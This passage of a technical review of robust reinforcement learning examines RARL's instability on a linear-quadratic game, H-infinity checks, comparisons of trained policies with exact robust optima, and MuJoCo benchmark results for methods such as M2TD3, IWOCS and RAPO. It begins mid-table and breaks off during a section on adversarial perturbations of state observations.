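| --- | --- |
| Tanabe and colleagues aim "to guarantee the performance" in the real environment. | M2TD3 searches for a policy with a high worst-case return over a range of simulator parameters. No theorem bounds how close it gets. |
| Zhou and colleagues give "finite-time convergence guarantees for the proposed RNAC algorithm" and then test "our proposed RNAC approach". | RNAC converges with linear features and a small radius. The experiments test RNAC-PPO, a neural method with similar updates and, for double sampling, a much larger radius. |
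| Eysenbach and Levine call maximum-entropy RL a robust method "with appealing formal guarantees". | For each policy, a regularised objective gives a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set that depends on the policy. The bound may be close to zero. |

An accurate claim specifies the policy, the set of models and the kind of evidence. For the factory arm with loads of up to two kilograms, the manual could say: "We trained this controller to do well under the worst load up to two kilograms. In 30 simulated trials at each of ten loads, its lowest average success rate was 94 per cent. We have no proof for other loads." This is a weaker claim than citing the theorem would make, but a buyer could check every sentence of it.

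## Experiments on problems whose exact answer is known

A robustly trained policy may perform badly because the uncertainty set is so wide that even the exact robust optimum is a poor controller, or because training ended far from that optimum. We can't tell which on a simulated walking robot, because the optimum is unknown. Robust value iteration finds the optimum for small finite problems, and algebra gives it for linear systems.

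Suppose the exact robust policy has a worst-case return of 80 and the trained policy has one of 50. A better training method could recover the missing 30. If the trained policy reaches 79 and still fails on the machine, more training won't help, and the designer has to change the uncertainty set or the reward. This comparison also works for neural networks. In a problem with 500 states, one can run the network once in each state, record its action probabilities in a table, and compute the policy's worst-case return by robust policy evaluation.

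### RARL's alternating updates

Tanabe and colleagues criticised robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) for training the policy and the adversary in turns. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a modelling error acts like an extra force. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. The method therefore adds a second network, the adversary, which pushes on chosen parts of the robot, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper, and receives the negative of the policy's reward.

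The policy and adversary networks both start from random weights. The program holds the adversary fixed while it improves the policy for a set number of updates, then holds the policy fixed while it improves the adversary. This cycle is meant to repeat "until convergence", but the experiments stopped after 100 iterations on a pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. The goal is an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own, but the procedure doesn't test whether training has reached one.

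### A linear system that these updates destabilise

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried the scheme on linear systems with quadratic costs. The state in their simplest example is a single number x:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,\qquad A=2.7,\quad B=-0.45,\quad C=-0.15$$

Here u is the agent's control and w is the adversary's disturbance. If both do nothing, x grows 2.7-fold at every step. The cost of each step is

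$$Qx^2+R_uu^2-R_ww^2,\qquad Q=1,\quad R_u=1,\quad R_w=2.0736$$

The agent tries to minimise the total cost over all time, and the adversary tries to maximise it. The last term penalises the adversary for pushing, instead of setting a fixed limit on how hard it can push.

Each player's policy is one number, K for the agent and L for the adversary, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Together they give

$$x_{t+1}=(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)\,x_t$$

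so x dies out if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. The exact equilibrium is K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834. The factor is then 0.36, and the total cost is about 34 if x starts at 1. Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients, so their example has no sampling error, no critic and no neural network. If training fails, the cause must be the updates or the starting point.

One run starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0. The factor is 0.63, so the system is stable, and this looks like a sensible start. The program then updates the adversary while K stays fixed. For a stable pair that starts at x = 1, the total cost is

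$$\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)^2}$$

which comes to 37 at L = 0, 51 at L = 1, 103 at L = 2 and 513 at L = 2.4. It rises without limit as L approaches 2.47, where the factor reaches 1. The adversary therefore has no best reply, and L keeps climbing until one step carries it past 2.47 and x starts to grow for ever. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. Beyond that point the objective is no longer well defined, so learning can't continue.

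The second run starts at K = −6.6 and fails for a different reason. The factor is −0.27, and the adversary does have a best reply, L = −2.5606, which its updates find easily. The trouble starts when the agent responds. With L fixed, the adversary pushes with a force of 2.56x however much that costs it, so the cost per step is

$$(1+K^2-13.6)\,x^2$$

The agent can make this negative by using little control, and then a larger x is better for it. In effect, the agent gains from the penalty that the opponent keeps incurring for its pushes. The total is 54 at K = −6.6, 12 at K = −5, 4.6 at K = −4 and −54 at K = −3. It falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the system becomes unstable.

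The objective has an exact solution, which is a good controller, so the objective did not cause the failure in either run. The starting point and the order of moves determine the outcome. If the agent moves first, against an adversary that does nothing, alternating exact best responses give K = −5.20, −5.66, −5.41 and −5.54, and later values continue to converge towards the equilibrium.

This example refutes the idea that alternating updates will find the robust optimum from any reasonable start if the gradients are accurate enough. It doesn't show that the networks of Pinto and colleagues are unstable. Their adversary is limited by a maximum force instead of a penalty, and their episodes end after a limited number of steps, so returns can't diverge in the same way. The example is also compatible with good benchmark scores for RARL.

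### Checking the controller directly

A short calculation shows which values of K are safe against this adversary. Write a = A − BK for the factor without a disturbance. If a is positive and the adversary pushes with a constant force w, the state settles at Cw/(1 − a). If a is negative, the adversary does most damage by reversing its push at every step, and the size of the state settles at |Cw|/(1 − |a|). In both cases the adversary pays R_w w² per step and inflicts a cost of (Q + R_u K²)x². To stop it from profiting for ever, the controller must satisfy

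$$\frac{(Q+R_uK^2)\,C^2}{(1-|a|)^2}\ <\ R_w$$

In a system with a single state variable, no other pattern of pushes is more profitable, so a stable controller that passes this check has a finite worst-case cost.

| Controller | K | a | Left-hand side | Below 2.0736? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the first run | −4.6 | 0.63 | 3.64 | No |
| Start of the second run | −6.6 | −0.27 | 1.88 | Yes |
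| Equilibrium | −5.4957 | 0.23 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Optimum with no adversary | −5.20 | 0.36 | 1.54 | Yes |

Every K between about −6.66 and −4.95 passes the check. Without a disturbance, the stable range is wider, from −8.22 to −3.78, so a controller can be stable in the nominal simulator and still fail the check.

The controller in the last row, which ignores the adversary, has a worst-case cost of 35.5, compared with 34.0 at the equilibrium. Ordinary RL would therefore have found a nearly optimal robust controller for this system, while RARL ends in instability from either of the two starts above.

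For systems with many state variables, engineers use a general form of the check called the bounded real lemma. With a single state variable, K passes if and only if there is a positive number P such that, for every state x and disturbance w that aren't both zero,

$$P\,(ax+Cw)^2+(Q+R_uK^2)\,x^2-R_ww^2\ <\ P\,x^2$$

For K = −6.6, P = 65 works. The inequality then limits each step's cost to the drop in 65x². When we add up the steps, everything cancels except the first term, so the total cost is at most 65 times the square of the initial state. This bound holds for every sequence of disturbances, including ones that no linear adversary would produce. The exact worst case is 54 times the square of the initial state. For K = −4.6, no P works. With more variables, P becomes a matrix, and standard software can search for it.

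The same inequality also applies to errors in the model. An error in the coefficient 2.7 acts like a disturbance proportional to x, and the controller K = −6.6 stays stable if the true coefficient differs from 2.7 by up to 0.69, even if the error varies over time.

This check belongs to H-infinity control, the branch of control theory Pinto and colleagues name as their inspiration. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) describes its central problem as linear-quadratic control against worst-case disturbances of limited average power. The H-infinity norm measures how strongly a controlled system amplifies disturbances. With the costs above as weights, a stable controller passes the check if this norm is below 1. The norm is 1.33 for K = −4.6, 0.95 for K = −6.6 and 0.75 at the equilibrium.

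RARL uses the worst-case disturbance from this theory but omits the check. A control engineer can test K = −6.6 regardless of how it was found, but someone who has only the training curve of a RARL policy has to trust that the adversary found the most harmful disturbance.

### A method that provably converges

Zhang and colleagues also give a version of the training that works, which uses two loops. The inner loop trains the adversary against the current K until it reaches the best reply L(K). The outer loop then moves K by one natural-gradient step against that reply. Unlike in the second failed run, the agent cannot exploit a fixed adversary, because the inner loop retrains the adversary after each update to K.

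They prove that if the first K passes the check and the outer step is small enough, every later K also passes and the sequence converges to the equilibrium. From K = −6.6, the largest permitted step size is about 0.018. One step of that size moves K to about −5.8, and the next to about −5.7. The guarantee covers the controller throughout training, which would matter if the learning took place on a real machine. The proved convergence rate is slow, since the error bound shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of steps.

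If the first K fails the check, it must be adjusted before adversarial training begins. Starting from K = −4.6, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly estimated how the H-infinity norm changes with K and moved K to reduce it, until the norm fell below 1, which in this system happens when K is below about −4.95. Alternating single updates for the two players then converged quickly to the equilibrium. Simultaneous updates also worked in many of their simulations when the starting K passed the check. However, they found cases where making several adversary updates per agent update failed even from a K that passed, and their proof covers only the two-loop method.

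The proof doesn't carry over to neural policies, because several of its steps depend on linearity:

- In the linear game, any pair of policies at which both gradients vanish is an equilibrium. A neural policy and its adversary can settle where neither improves locally although a much more harmful disturbance exists.
- The inner loop provably finds the best linear reply. Training an adversary network comes with no such assurance, so the outer loop could improve the policy against the wrong disturbance.
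- The method needs a start that passes the check. RARL starts from random weights, and for a nonlinear network there is no equally simple formula (certificates for such controllers exist, but they take much more computation).
- *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) notes that the game's solution and the H-infinity controller coincide only under special conditions such as linearity.

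Zhang and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, where the paper appeared, remarked that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice and asked whether classical robust control could produce these policies directly, given that the system matrices are known. It can for the example above, so that example is more useful as a test of RARL than as an application. Later work on linear games, such as *Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (2026), again proves convergence for linear dynamics.

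The linear check still has a limited use for neural controllers. Near the upright position, a smooth network that balances a pole behaves almost like a linear controller, with the slopes of its output in place of K. A network that fails the check there has a weakness that the adversary may have missed. Passing gives some evidence about how the network handles small disturbances near the balance point, but not about whether it can recover a pole that is already falling.

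### Robust Q-learning against RARL on Taxi

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) compared RARL with a method that provably reaches the robust optimum. The comparison used Taxi, a standard test problem in which a program drives around a five-by-five grid to pick up and deliver a passenger. Taxi has only 500 states, so both methods stored their values in tables.

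In their uncertainty set, the nominal model determines the next state with probability 1 − R, and the adversary may send the process to any state it likes with probability R. Robust Q-learning keeps a value for each state-action pair. After each move from s to s′ with reward r, it shifts the value of that pair towards

$$r+\gamma\big[(1-R)\,V(s')+R\,\min_{z}V(z)\big]$$

where V(z) is the value of the best action in state z. No second player needs training, because the program can read the worst state off the table. Wang and Zou prove that the table converges to the exact robust values if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and, unlike Roy and colleagues, they need no extra condition on the discount factor.

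For RARL, Wang and Zou let an adversary choose the next state with probability R, so RARL and robust Q-learning had the same objective and differed only in how they tried to solve it. They trained the RARL agent by Q-learning against a fixed adversary, then trained the adversary against the fixed agent, and kept alternating. The step size was 0.2 and the discount factor 0.9. After each iteration, they tested the policies in an environment that jumped, with a set probability, to the state with the lowest learned value. Robust Q-learning earned more reward than RARL and varied less between runs.

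This is evidence against alternating training in a second, very different setting. But the results are reward curves with no line for the exact robust optimum, so they don't show how far either method fell short of it. The test also used learned values to pick the worst state, which can select the wrong state early in training.

A modern computer could have computed the missing line in a few seconds at most. At this discount, 66 sweeps of robust value iteration cut the error a thousandfold, which takes about 200,000 updates with Taxi's six actions.

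With this uncertainty set, the term with the minimum is the same for every action, like the weight penalty of Zhou and colleagues, so it can't change the best action in a task that never ends. In such a task, the optimal robust policy is the optimal nominal policy for a discount of γ(1 − R), which is 0.72 when γ = 0.9 and R = 0.2. The term can change the policy in Taxi, because the task ends when the passenger arrives. A method that does well on this set may have learned little more than to discount future rewards more heavily.

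### Recent comparisons with exact robust solutions

Comparisons between trained neural networks and exact robust solutions are still rare. One of the closest is in the economics paper *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (2026), which trains networks on a consumption and saving problem that has an exact formula for its solution. A parameter sets the strength of the robustness adjustment, and raising it makes the problem harder to solve numerically. At a high setting of 200, the relative error of the network's value function was mostly around or below 0.0001, while conventional value iteration had errors between 0.0001 and 0.001.

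So training can find a neural network that accurately represents a robust solution. However, this problem's solution is smooth over a range of capital, and robustness enters through an exponential adjustment to future value, so there is no need to train a second network, the part of RARL that failed in the linear example.

Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, compared learned policies with exact robust dynamic programming on a coin-toss game and a supply-chain problem. The adversary can shift probability between next states, within a budget that limits how much it moves and how far. The policies were tables with one adjustable number for each time, state and action, so the results reflect the learning rule without any error from a neural network.

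The full method chose the exact action everywhere in five of the six settings. In the sixth, the supply chain with the largest budget, it differed in 7 per cent of cases, though its values were within 0.03 of the exact ones. Hafsi and colleagues then removed the gradient term that carries the effect of the policy's later choices back through the worst-case model. The reduced version's actions differed from the exact solution in about 62 to 64 per cent of cases on the coin toss and 86 per cent on the supply chain. Both versions had the same objective, so comparing them with the exact solution shows that the learning rule caused the errors. The removed term is too important for the reduced version to count as a serious rival, but a programmer could leave it out by mistake, and a training curve alone might not reveal the error.

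Exact solutions are also becoming available for larger problems. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) reports exact robust values for an aircraft problem with 11,153 states. At the smallest uncertainty level, the slowest method took about 45 minutes to find a value of 0.85, a faster one found the same value in 45 seconds, and a cruder approximation gave 0.83 in 5 seconds. At the largest uncertainty level, the exact value was 0.04 and the cruder approximation gave 0.004, a tenfold underestimate that could be detected only because the exact value was known.

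*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) runs robust value iteration on environments from Gymnasium, a standard collection of RL tasks, using transition tables taken from the software. The experiments are meant to compare running times, but anyone who trains a robust network on one of these small tasks can compute the optimum in the same way and report how far the network falls short of it.

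## Benchmark comparisons of trained networks

For larger problems such as simulated walking robots, where no exact solution is available, researchers train networks by several methods, run them in the same altered simulators and compare the scores. The comparison shows which method did better and by how much, but not how close any network came to the robust optimum.

### The lowest score on a grid

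Much of the later work reuses tests that Tanabe and colleagues introduced in 2022 to evaluate M2TD3, their method of training a policy against the simulator parameters that its critic estimates to be worst. The 19 tasks use six robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, and a humanoid that has to stand up. Each task has one to three uncertain parameters, such as a floor friction between 0.1 and 4. For each method and task, they trained ten networks for 2 to 5 million steps each.

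Each network was tested on every combination of ten equally spaced values across each parameter's range, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 simulators for one, two or three parameters. Total reward was averaged over 30 episodes in each simulator, and the lowest of these averages was the network's worst-case score.

If the averages are accurate, this score is an upper bound on the true worst case, because the network could do worse at parameter values between the grid points. On the friction range above, the grid tests 0.1, 0.53, 0.97 and so on, but skips the half-cheetah's nominal friction of 0.4. A network whose robot fell over only at frictions between 0.2 and 0.5 would keep a perfect score. The grid also holds the parameters fixed during each episode, so the score doesn't measure performance when friction changes as the robot runs.

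Noise has the opposite effect and lowers the score. Suppose a network's true average is 50 in all 1,000 simulators, and single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 20. The lowest of the 1,000 measured averages will then be about 38 by chance alone. Published scores can therefore be too low or too high, but only a score that is too high could mislead someone into trusting a weak controller.

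### Domain randomization against RARL

The table shows the mean worst-case score of ten networks on four of the tasks. TD3, the ordinary RL algorithm that M2TD3 builds on, was trained only at the nominal parameters. Tanabe and colleagues report some scores in hundreds in one table and thousands in another, so all the scores here are in plain points.

| Task and uncertain parameters | M2TD3 | Domain randomization | RARL | TD3 |
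| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah: friction, torso mass | 2,610 | 2,120 | −700 | −530 |
| Hopper: friction, torso mass | 533 | 468 | 334 | 210 |
| Pendulum on a cart: pole mass | 822 | 318 | 153 | 24 |
| Humanoid: torso mass, foot mass | 65,000 | 73,100 | 57,800 | 73,000 |

On the pendulum task, TD3 scores the maximum of 1,000 with the nominal pole but 24 with the worst pole on the grid. M2TD3 recovers most of that loss. M2TD3's worst-case score is higher than TD3's on 18 of the 19 tasks and higher than domain randomization's on 13.

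RARL, which alternates between training a policy and training an adversary, does much worse. Domain randomization, which optimises only the average score, has a better worst-case score than RARL on 18 of the 19 tasks. TD3 with no robust training beats RARL on 16.

Tanabe and colleagues attribute RARL's poor results to its alternating updates, which often fail to converge. On some tasks its policies performed poorly at every parameter value, so these networks had not learned to walk. They add that RARL's critic doesn't receive the simulator parameters as an input, so the environment keeps changing without any corresponding change in what the critic is given.

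Tanabe and colleagues also ran the methods on different underlying algorithms. RARL used DDPG, while domain randomization used TD3, which was designed to improve on DDPG. They also built a DDPG version of their own method, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the training method. This version beat RARL on all 19 tasks, so the way RARL trains does seem to be at fault. But it beat domain randomization on only 7 tasks, compared with 13 for the TD3 version. Changing the algorithm reversed the result against domain randomization on eight tasks, with the TD3 version alone winning on seven and the DDPG version alone winning on one.

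Domain randomization can also beat M2TD3, as it does on the humanoid task above. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that a worst case is harder to optimise stably than an average. Their results support this. A softer version of M2TD3 that trains against a weighted average of several bad parameter values, instead of the single worst one, had a higher worst-case score than M2TD3 on 9 of the 19 tasks.

### The RRLS suite

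Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) turned these tasks into a public benchmark, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*). It contains the same six robots, with parameter ranges mostly from M2TD3 and an alternative set of disturbing forces from RARL. They tested five methods on five of the robots, with three uncertain parameters each, and trained ten networks per method for 5 million steps. This time every method ran on TD3, which removes the confusion over DDPG.

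The table gives the mean worst-case score over the ten networks, with the standard deviation between networks:

| Robot | M2TD3 | Domain randomization | RARL | TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,323 ± 649 | 20 ± 395 | 960 ± 744 | −124 ± 824 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,032 ± 410 | 2,211 ± 916 | −212 ± 219 | −546 ± 159 |
| Hopper | 274 ± 132 | 245 ± 167 | 170 ± 46 | 69 ± 43 |
| Humanoid | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 67,822 ± 21,555 | 64,577 ± 16,607 |
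| Walker (two legs) | 2,214 ± 1,330 | 1,318 ± 778 | 360 ± 186 | 114 ± 211 |

RARL now beats plain TD3 on all five robots, so its poor results in 2022 were at least partly due to the underlying algorithm. Domain randomization still has a better worst case than RARL on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, but a worse one on the ant and humanoid. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse.) Zouitine and colleagues suggest that the half-cheetah doesn't need cautious training because it is so well balanced, even when its mass or friction changes.

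The fifth method, NR-MDP, mixes an adversary's actions into the policy's own. It scored below plain TD3 on every robot. NR-MDP trained against disturbed actions, whereas the grid changes masses and friction, so the test isn't quite fair. Still, the result suggests that robustness to one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another.

M2TD3 has the highest mean on four of the five robots, but with ten networks per method, its lead over domain randomization is clear only on the ant. On the half-cheetah, hopper and humanoid, the gap is smaller than its standard error. On the walker, the gap of 896 is a little under two standard errors.

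On the ant, domain randomization averages 7,501 over the whole grid and M2TD3 averages 5,577, but their worst-case scores are 20 and 2,323, respectively. With three uncertain parameters, the bad combinations can make up such a small part of the range that failing there hardly lowers the average. An engineer who expects typical conditions would choose domain randomization here, while one who can't rule out the bad combinations would choose M2TD3.

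The benchmark scores are averages over ten networks, but an engineer deploys only one. If the walker scores follow a bell curve, about one M2TD3 network in six has a worst-case score below 900, and a randomly chosen M2TD3 network would have a lower worst-case score than a randomly chosen domain-randomized one about 28 per cent of the time. Because the method with the better average may still produce the worse controller, the test that matters for deployment is one on the chosen network.

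The suite also includes a test of each RARL policy against the adversary it trained with. On the walker, the policy scores 3,450 in this test, compared with 360 on the grid, and scores were also lower on the grid for the other four robots. If the adversary controlled the same three parameters, as the set-up suggests, it failed to find much worse conditions that a simple grid could find. A score against the training adversary is only an upper bound on the worst-case score, and here the bound was very loose.

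Papers sometimes report different scores for the same method. For the ant with three uncertain parameters, Tanabe and colleagues reported a worst-case score of about 100 for M2TD3. Zouitine and colleagues used the original M2TD3 code, the same parameter ranges and the same number of steps, and got 2,323. A different version of the simulator might explain the difference, which is as large as the gap between M2TD3 and domain randomization on that robot. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much safer than comparisons across papers.

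### Fixed parameters and rectangular methods

The uncertainty sets in these benchmarks aren't rectangular, as Zouitine and colleagues point out, so the standard theorems don't apply to them. A method built on the robust Bellman operator optimizes for the worst case over a larger set, in which the walker's mass can change from one step to the next.

M3DDPG, one of the methods that Tanabe and colleagues tested in 2022, assumes that the adversary picks new parameters at every step. Their own DDPG version assumes that the parameters stay fixed, as they do in the test. Their version had the better worst-case score on 17 of the 19 tasks. On the half-cheetah with uncertain friction, it scored 2,240 and M3DDPG scored −130. Tanabe and colleagues conclude that M3DDPG was too conservative because it was trained against a stronger adversary than necessary. M3DDPG might do better on a robot whose load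 shifts as it walks.

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) starts from the case where the parameters are fixed. Its method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), begins with a policy trained by domain randomization. A search program, rather than an adversary that learns alongside the policy, finds the parameters at which this policy gets the lowest return. Ordinary RL then trains a new policy for those parameters alone. IWOCS keeps all the policies and, in each state, follows the one whose critic predicts the lowest return, or the original policy if none of the critics was trained on similar states. It then searches again for the worst parameters, this time for this combined policy.

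IWOCS avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, because each round is an ordinary RL problem. In a 36-cell maze with an unknown wind strength, a tabular version found the exact robust value after two rounds, but the method isn't guaranteed to find it in general. The argument for it relies on rectangular uncertainty sets, which the authors acknowledge the MuJoCo tasks don't have, and the search can stop too early. In four of ten runs on a humanoid task, IWOCS stopped after one round with the same worst-case score as the domain-randomized policy it started from.

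IWOCS had a higher worst-case score than M2TD3 on six of the 11 tasks compared, using the scores that Tanabe and colleagues had published for M2TD3. The comparison used ten seeds and the same number of training steps. On the hopper with uncertain friction and torso mass, IWOCS scored 3,268, against 533 for M2TD3. On the ant with two uncertain masses, it scored 900, against 4,130 for M2TD3.

Much of IWOCS's sixfold gain over M2TD3 on the hopper task comes from its base algorithm rather than from a better way to handle the worst case. IWOCS uses soft actor-critic (SAC), while M2TD3 uses TD3. The IWOCS paper reports in an appendix that plain SAC, trained only at the nominal parameters, scores 1,400 on this task, already more than double M2TD3's score. The fairer comparison is therefore between IWOCS and plain SAC, where IWOCS still brings a large improvement, from 1,400 to 3,268.

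Their headline figure, an average gain 2.04 times M2TD3's gain over TD3, is also miscalculated. The figure is for a variant that searches for the worst parameters on a grid, much like the one in the final test. On five tasks, the calculation uses TD3's score with the wrong power of ten, so that 210 points on the hopper task become 21. With the correct scores the average is about 2.3, so the error understated the method's gain. But the two hopper tasks account for most of that average, and on the ant with three uncertain parameters the method does worse than plain TD3.

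### Robust Gymnasium

The benchmarks discussed so far all change the robot's physics. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of disturbances. It has more than 60 tasks, including controlling robot arms and dexterous hands, driving, and multi-agent tasks. Users can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. Each disturbance can be random, adversarial or a lasting change, and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

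Gu and colleagues tested ordinary and robust methods on some of these tasks, and most of the methods did badly. One robust method, OMPO, lost much of its reward on the ant when gravity and wind varied, and on the hopper when the lengths of its torso and foot varied. On two robot-arm tasks, including opening a door whose distance and handle height change together, the robust method RSC kept its reward stable, while two other robust methods did worse. They also used a large language model as an adversary to falsify the ant's observations, which lowered PPO's reward more than uniform random noise did.

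These results show that methods their designers call robust can fail under disturbances they weren't built for. Gu and colleagues mostly report the reward in the environment where the policy is deployed, and don't search a set of models for the lowest reward, so their scores don't estimate worst-case performance. The scores therefore can't confirm or overturn the ranking of M2TD3, RARL and domain randomization, which also aren't among the robust methods they tested.

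### Newer training methods

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, try to make adversarial training more stable by giving the policy and the adversary several critics each, so that one bad value estimate does less damage. Early in training, the method explores more where the critics disagree, and later it becomes more cautious. In simulated MuJoCo tasks with five seeds, they report better performance and stability than several earlier methods, including QARL, which gradually makes its adversary more rational during training. Their robustness curves show average returns over altered environments, so they are better evidence of typical performance than of worst-case performance.

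*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* leaves the trained network unchanged and uses a planner while the robot runs. The planner uses a learned model to predict future states, shifts each one in the direction that most lowers its value, and picks actions that still do well. The paper tests this on the hopper and a simple reaching arm, with five seeds and 20 episodes per network in each condition. Under changes in mass, friction, damping and gearing, returns fell less than those of the unmodified policy, which was trained with MBPO.

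The method depends on not relying too heavily on its learned model. On the arm, the planner did worse than the unmodified policy when it kept predicting where several learned models disagreed. Planning without an adversary gave much of the benefit on that task. The paper compares the method with MBPO and with this plain planner, but not with any robustly trained network, so it doesn't show whether the method is better than robust training. It also acknowledges that planning several steps ahead has no formal guarantee.

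Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, train on an ensemble of simulators with different parameters. Their method, RAPO, gives more weight to the simulators in which the critic predicts low values. A second network sets how strongly to favour the worse of the sampled next states. On the two-legged walker, they scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, each from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value. Over five seeds, RAPO roughly matched PPO near the nominal value. Farther from it, RAPO kept much more of its reward than PPO, PPO with domain randomization, RARL or EPOpt, which concentrates on the worst of its sampled training episodes. The test therefore left out combinations such as a heavy robot with weak motors.

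They also trained a simulated drone to carry a load on a cable along a set path. In the harder test, the load was at least twice as heavy and the cable at least twice as long as in training, and the range of random forces was twice as large.

| Method | Crashes in the harder test | Error in the harder test (cm) | Error in training conditions (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
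| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

This is a large gain with almost no loss of performance in normal conditions. The errors leave out the flights that crashed, so the table, if anything, understates the other methods' errors. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 episodes, but 12 and 16 per cent of 20 aren't whole numbers, so they may have run more. If they tested RAPO on only 20 flights, seeing no crashes is consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 14 per cent.

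The experiments support RAPO better than one of the paper's theoretical statements does. Kim and Sreenath write that "robustness is guaranteed beyond the finite set of sampled environments". Their uncertainty set limits the KL divergence from the nominal model, and a KL limit only lets the adversary reweight next states that the nominal model can produce. Each simulator in the ensemble is deterministic, so the set contains only mixtures of the simulators' predictions. If the ensemble has robots of 8, 10 and 12 kilograms, a robot of 11 kilograms will usually move to a state that none of the three reaches, which puts it outside the set. The tests suggest that RAPO would control that robot, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

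### Trials on physical machines

All the scores above come from simulators. Zhou and colleagues also ran their neural method, RNAC-PPO, on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a real navigation task. They report that the policy performed robustly. Their theorems don't cover this network, so the evidence for that claim is the trial itself.

A trial like this uses the real machine, so it avoids the doubt, present with any simulator, about whether the test matches reality. But a few drives cover far fewer conditions than a grid of 1,000 simulators and provide little evidence about rare failures. They also can't show that the worst-case objective caused the success, since a network trained another way might have coped with the same floor and motors.

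Domain randomization is the obvious alternative to worst-case training. Zouitine and colleagues note that it has worked convincingly in applications, and cite the robot hand that OpenAI trained to solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019. Engineers have used domain randomization more often than worst-case training, so this record doesn't prove that it works better on hardware. To settle the question, someone would have to train networks with each method, using the same parameter ranges and underlying algorithm, and run several of each on the same robot.

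## Re-tests with stronger searches for the worst case

A policy can do well against the adversary it trained with and still be fragile, as RARL's walker was on the benchmark grid. A more demanding test is to freeze the policy's weights, train a new adversary against that policy alone, and measure how far the policy's return falls. The new adversary can choose a different disturbance at every step, which a grid of fixed simulators can't test.

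Freezing the policy also simplifies the search because the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP, as in robust policy evaluation. If that MDP is small and tabular, it can be solved exactly. For a neural policy on a simulated robot, the tester has to train the adversary with deep RL, which gives only an approximate solution.

### False sensor readings

Much of this re-testing concerns policies trained to resist false observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues set out the problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the linear example.) At each step, the adversary replaces the true state with a false reading in which each number may be off by at most ε. The policy acts on the false reading, but the robot moves according to its true state.

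Here the adversary can change the state the policy observes but not the transition probabilities, whereas in a robust MDP the policy observes the true state and the transition probabilities are uncertain. This changes which policies are best. Suppose there are three states with two actions each. The second action pays 1 in state A, the first pays 1 in states B and C, and the others pay nothing. A policy that picks the paying action in every state earns 100 at γ = 0.99. If the adversary can show B when the state is A, and A when it is B or C, the same policy earns 0. A policy that picks actions by tossing a fair coin earns 50 on average with or without the adversary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that sometimes no memoryless policy is best from every state, whereas a robust MDP with an sa-rectangular set always has one.

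They bound the damage by how much a false reading can change the policy's behaviour. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities for any true state and those for any permitted false reading of it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy loses at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]d$$

At γ = 0.99 the factor is 19,802, so the bound rules nothing out once d exceeds about 0.005. SA-PPO adds a penalty to PPO for the largest shift in the average action that a false reading could cause. It sums this penalty over the states visited in training, while the theorem's bound depends on the largest value over all states. The theorem therefore motivates the penalty, but any claim about the trained network has to be supported by tests.

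### The hopper under three attacks

The one-legged hopper has 11 readings, and in all three papers discussed here the adversary can shift each reading by up to 0.075 on a normalised scale. In the 2020 tests, the SA-PPO hopper scored 3,704 without an attack and 1,224 under the worst of five attacks. Ordinary PPO scored 3,168 and 733.

The most effective of the 2020 attacks used Robust Sarsa, which learns how valuable each action is under the frozen policy, then shows the policy the reading that leads to the least valuable action. Those values assume that the policy will see true readings from the next step onwards, so the attack looks for the worst single mistake and can miss a series of small errors that together tip the robot over.

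In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed this limitation by training the adversary with RL, so that it plans ahead. They put "optimal" in quotation marks for the neural version because a network only approximates the optimal adversary.

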